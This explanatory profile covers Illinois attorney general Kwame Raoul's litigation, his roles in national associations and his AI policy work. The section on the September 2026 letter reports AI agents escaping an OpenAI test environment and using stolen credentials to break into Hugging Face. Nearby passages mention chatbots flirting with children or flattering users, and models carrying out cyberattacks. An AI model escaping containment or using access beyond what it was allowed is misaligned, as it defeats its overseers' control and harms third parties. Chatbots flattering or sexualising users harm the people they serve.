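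The main federal case is *Barnett v. Raoul*, in which gun owners and dealers argue that the ban violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms. The central dispute is whether the banned rifles are common weapons for self-defence, as the challengers say, or so close to military weapons that states may prohibit them. Stephen McGlynn, a federal judge in southern Illinois, blocked the ban in April 2023. The federal appeals court in Chicago reversed his decision that November, finding that the state was likely to win.

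In July 2024 the United States Supreme Court declined to step in at that stage. After a full trial, McGlynn ruled against the ban again in November 2024. The appeals court kept the ban in force during Raoul's appeal and heard arguments in September 2025. According to his campaign biography, written after the trial, Raoul is still defending the ban.

An attorney general has a duty to defend state laws but can stop defending one before the case has run its full course. In 2023 Raoul backed a law that let his office sue anti-abortion pregnancy centres for deceptive practices. A federal judge blocked it within days, finding that it probably violated free speech. That December Raoul agreed to a permanent order against enforcing it.

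### Violent crime and public corruption

Raoul had spent much of his second term challenging the Trump administration in court. Fioretti thought this was the wrong priority and said he would give more attention to violent crime and public corruption, according to Law360's *Raoul, Fioretti Offer Contrasting Priorities For Ill. AG's Office*.

Raoul had defended his record on crime a year earlier, when President Trump threatened to send federal officers to police Chicago. In his office's *Attorney General Kwame Raoul Issues Statement in Response to Comments* (2025), he said he had worked successfully with the FBI and other federal agencies throughout his tenure, and that violent crime in Chicago had fallen over the past year. His campaign also points out that the Illinois Association of Chiefs of Police named him Public Official of the Year.

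The joint investigations are a better answer to Fioretti than the falling crime figures. Violence can fall for many reasons, and Raoul's office handles only a small part of Chicago's criminal cases. Fioretti's promise had the same limit, because county state's attorneys would still have prosecuted most violent crime if he had won.

Fioretti had a stronger point on corruption. Raoul's 2018 platform promised to help local and federal authorities prosecute officials, but federal prosecutors brought the biggest Illinois corruption case of his tenure, against former House speaker Michael Madigan. A jury convicted Madigan of bribery and other crimes in 2025. Federal prosecutors have long led such cases in Illinois, partly because they have broader investigative powers. The state law on statewide grand juries covers listed offences such as drug and gun trafficking, and Republican legislators have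 tried to add public corruption to the list. Without that change, Fioretti would also have struggled to build large corruption cases as attorney general.

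## What part does Raoul play among the country's attorneys general, including on artificial intelligence?

Most of the lawsuits that Fioretti complained about were joint efforts with other Democratic attorneys general. Raoul also works regularly with Republicans, mainly on consumer protection and artificial intelligence (AI). On 19 November 2026, he announced both that he had joined a bipartisan coalition against a railway merger and that he wanted the new majorities in Congress to hold hearings on abuses in immigration enforcement.

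### Two national associations

The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) dates from 1907 and includes attorneys general of both parties from the states, the District of Columbia and the territories. It trains their staff, shares information and sends joint letters. Its presidency alternates between the parties, according to Ballotpedia's *National Association of Attorneys General*.

Raoul has sat on the thirteen-member committee that governs the association. NAAG's *Executive Committee* lists him as one of eight at-large members, four chosen by the president and four by the president-elect. The list is undated, but Oregon's Ellen Rosenblum heads it. She was elected president in December 2023, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Ellen Rosenblum Elected as President* (2023), so Raoul held the seat in 2024. It is unclear whether he kept it. He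 was not among the four officers that NAAG announced for 2026.

Raoul has a bigger role in the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA), which exists to win elections and does so by raising money for Democratic candidates, buying advertising and advising campaigns. It took in $22.1 million in 2024, about six times as much as in 2011, according to Ballotpedia's *Democratic Attorneys General Association*. In November 2024, DAGA (2024) named Raoul co-chair for the coming year with Kathy Jennings of Delaware. A year later, DAGA (2025) announced that Keith Ellison of Minnesota would replace Jennings and that Raoul would stay. No announcement about the 2027 co-chairs had surfaced by early December 2026.

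Raoul and Ellison therefore led DAGA through the 2026 elections, with more than 30 attorney general posts on the ballot, including Raoul's own. After the Democrats' five gains, a majority of states will soon have a Democratic attorney general, according to an NPR report quoted in Political Wire's *New Attorneys General May Reshape Justice System* (2026). One of the winners is Nathan Johnson of Texas (Brown, *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system*, 2026). Texas matters more than most states because its Republican attorneys general often led the suits against Democratic presidents. DAGA's money presumably helped, but Democrats had a good year everywhere, and no one can tell how much the co-chairs contributed.

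Raoul also chairs diversity, equity and inclusion work at the Progressive State Leaders Committee, according to NAWL. The group supports the Democratic attorneys general in their lawsuits against the Trump administration and keeps the most quoted count of their results.

### How the states sue together

In a multistate action, each attorney general decides whether to join and represents only their own state. Each state normally has to show that it suffers some harm itself, such as lost federal money or higher costs. A few offices usually write most of the complaint and argue the case, while the rest supply evidence from their own states. Joining can therefore take a lot of work or very little, and it is hard to tell from a long list of signatures which offices did most of the work.

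States have had another reason to join multistate lawsuits since June 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court restricted judges' power to block a federal policy nationwide. Courts can still protect the states that sued, but a state that didn't join may not benefit if they win.

Raoul has joined three suits over tariffs. Twelve states, including Illinois, filed the first in April 2025 to challenge tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a law on economic emergencies. The Supreme Court ruled those tariffs illegal in February 2026. Trump then imposed a 10% global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act. A trade court ruled that tariff illegal too but left it in force during the appeal, and it expired in July.

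The administration replaced it with tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on imports from 60 countries, which it accused of failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labour. These countries supply 99% of American imports. Raoul and 22 other attorneys general sued again on 3 August (Miller, 2026, *AG Raoul is staying busy*). The new tariffs rest on Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows a response to other countries' unfair trade practices. The states argue that such a response has to be tailored, and that a tariff on nearly all imports is just the president's general tariff policy relabelled.

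The states won the first two rounds in court, but tariffs continued because the administration kept using other laws to impose them. The second win had little practical effect because that tariff stayed in place until it expired.

On the same day, the 23 attorneys general sued over the personal data of families who receive Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a federal welfare programme. They argue that new federal rules could give immigration authorities access to Social Security numbers. Raoul's office also has to defend Illinois against federal demands. A few days earlier, a federal judge had ruled that the state did not have to hand over its complete voter registration data. Judges in 18 other federal districts had ruled the same way in nearly identical cases.

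*Raoul says new Democratic AGs will add “bandwidth” to Trump fights* (Miller, 2026) cites the Progressive State Leaders Committee's count of more than 150 state suits against the administration since Trump's second term began, and 80 wins in nearly 100 court rulings. The Committee supports the suits and Raoul holds a post there, so it is not neutral. Its count of wins also includes temporary orders, which a higher court can reverse, and one suit can produce several rulings. Even so, a generous definition of winning probably doesn't explain all of an 80% success rate.

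The Times Weekly reported that Illinois legislators raised the general operating budget of Raoul's office by $15.7 million, or 22.4%, partly because of these suits. That implies an increase from about $70 million to about $86 million. In November 2026 Raoul said that the Democratic offices had been "admittedly, strained" and that the newly elected attorneys general would help with the work.

### The National Guard in Chicago

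Illinois brought its best-known case against the Trump administration with the city of Chicago rather than with other states. In October 2025, Trump took control of about 300 members of the Illinois National Guard over Governor Pritzker's objection and sent in Guard members from Texas. He said they would protect federal immigration officers and buildings. Raoul's office and the city sued, and a federal judge blocked the deployment within days.

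On 23 December the Supreme Court refused to lift that order, with three justices dissenting. The relevant law lets a president call up the Guard when he is unable to execute federal law "with the regular forces". The administration took this to mean civilian officers. The court thought it probably meant the regular military, so the president would first need a legal basis for using soldiers to enforce the law in Illinois, and the administration had not identified one. The decision was preliminary, but about a week later Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago.

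### What Raoul started, co-led and signed on AI

Raoul initiated one Illinois law on AI and co-led one national letter. In most of his office's other AI actions, he was one of dozens of participants. His office often lists these activities together, which makes his role look more uniform than it was.

| Date | Action | Raoul's role | Other attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Illinois law on AI-made child sexual abuse images | Initiated | None |
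| May 2025 | Letter against a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Signed | 39 |
| August 2025 | Letter to AI companies about chatbots and children | Co-led | 43 |
| November 2025 | Letter against a renewed ban on state AI laws | Signed | 35 |
| 2026 | Demand that xAI stop sexual images made without consent | Joined | Number not given |
| September 2026 | Letter calling for federal AI regulation | Signed | 25 |
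| October 2026 | Filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy | Joined | 40 |

The 2024 law bans using AI to create child sexual abuse images if they involve real children or are obscene. These limits probably reflect a 2002 Supreme Court ruling that the First Amendment protects some computer-made images that meet neither condition. In 2024 Raoul also published a guide to help voters recognise and report AI-generated election misinformation.

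The August 2025 letter followed reports about internal documents at Meta. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), Meta had authorised its chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children as young as eight. Raoul led the letter with another Democrat, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee. It went to twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and smaller firms that make companion chatbots.

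NAAG, which sent the letter, acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action. It may still have legal value, because the attorneys general told the companies they would answer for harm they knowingly caused, and a company that received the letter will find it harder to claim that it did not know.

Later in 2025 Raoul joined a call for companies to deal with chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. The 2026 demand to xAI concerned its chatbot Grok, which had generated sexual images of people without their consent.

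Illinois was one of several states that began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit blamed the company's chatbots for a child's suicide. The chatbots play characters, including some that present themselves as therapists and doctors. The investigation identified possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

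Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which meant a buyer could acquire users' private conversations about their mental health and relationships, among the company's most sensitive assets. A new owner could also undo the company's restrictions on children's access to some features, because they were voluntary. Raoul and 40 colleagues asked for protections in any sale. By November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of the data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

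Raoul has also sued TikTok, over features of its app that he considers addictive and harmful to children.

### The September 2026 call for federal regulation

The broadest of the AI letters came after AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026. The agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing its task and can lead it to take reckless shortcuts. They added that Anthropic and Meta had since acknowledged their own incidents.

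New York's attorney general, Letitia James, led the letter. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), the signatories had five demands for any federal law:

- Federal oversight of safety tests and standards, under experts in AI safety.
- Government-led investigation of incidents, with public findings.
- Safety infrastructure, and experienced leaders who can make safety decisions free of pressure for profit.
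- International cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- No preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

Raoul said AI "must be immediately regulated" to protect infrastructure and national security. His earlier statements on AI were much narrower, mostly concerning children, fraud and elections. States could not fully meet this demand themselves, because they cannot negotiate with foreign governments over the pace of AI development.

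The signatories told Congress that they were already trying to hold the leading AI companies accountable under state law, but that only federal oversight could prevent future disasters, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). They doubted the companies would act fast enough on their own.

Raoul's office called the coalition bipartisan, but Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican attorney general to sign, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). More than a dozen Republicans had signed the May 2025 letter in defence of state laws. In August 2026, fifteen Republican attorneys general, including Drummond, had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. Attorneys general of both parties seem to agree that OpenAI warrants scrutiny, but to disagree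 about federal regulation.

### One national standard or many state laws

The demand for no preemption is part of a dispute that began in spring 2025, when a House committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a budget bill. Raoul signed the letter against the ban and said states needed "flexibility to respond" to new threats. The Senate rejected the ban 99–1 (JURIST, *Attorney general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). In November he signed a second letter after reports that lawmakers might attach a ban to a military funding bill. Congress left the ban out, but Trump warned states in December not to regulate AI. Six months later, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Illinois and other states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

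OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards instead of fifty separate state ones, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A company usually offers the same model everywhere, so it may have to satisfy several sets of rules at once. Large companies can afford the lawyers for that more easily than small ones. Offering the same model everywhere also lets a few big states effectively set rules for people who never elected their legislators. In January 2026 a group of organisations asked Congress to suspend certain state AI laws temporarily while it worked out a lasting framework. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) presents this as a way to give businesses a single, predictable standard.

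The attorneys general reply that there is no federal standard to replace the state laws. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025), they warned that the ten-year ban would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level". That was exaggerated, because federal consumer protection law would still have applied. But their main point is a good one, because a temporary suspension would immediately remove existing protections in return for a law that Congress might never pass.

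They also argue that states can respond faster. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025) lists existing state laws against AI-generated election misinformation, scam calls and the use of algorithms to raise prices.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, suggested a compromise in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*. He wrote that preemption would be appropriate if the federal law were strong and state attorneys general could enforce it. Colorado still signed the September 2026 letter, which ruled out preemption altogether. Raoul has not publicly offered a similar compromise. Attorneys general also have their own interest in opposing preemption, which would take away some of their power.

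### Enforcing the Illinois AI law

Raoul will soon have more of that power. On 6 July 2026 Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which regulates the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Dougherty (2026) reported that it was the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. Lawmakers modelled it on laws in California and New York, and hoped the three laws would together work as a national standard. They estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market.

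Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's emergency management agency will administer the law in consultation with the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The heavier obligations apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is small for companies of that size, and they might worry more about a public finding that they broke a safety law.

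The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, ten days before Raoul's second term ends and his third begins, but the audits do not start until 2028. A federal law preempting state rules could end his new role before he uses it.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that weak safeguards had let its models carry out cyberattacks. Reporters asked Raoul that week whether Illinois would sue too. He declined to discuss it, saying that "some of the best investigations come unannounced", and pointed out that a recent settlement between the states and Meta had come years after work on the issue began. He may have been hinting at an investigation or keeping his options open. If Illinois sues over the 2026 incidents, it will probably have to rely on older laws, such as the Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Practices Act, because the new AI law was not yet in force then.
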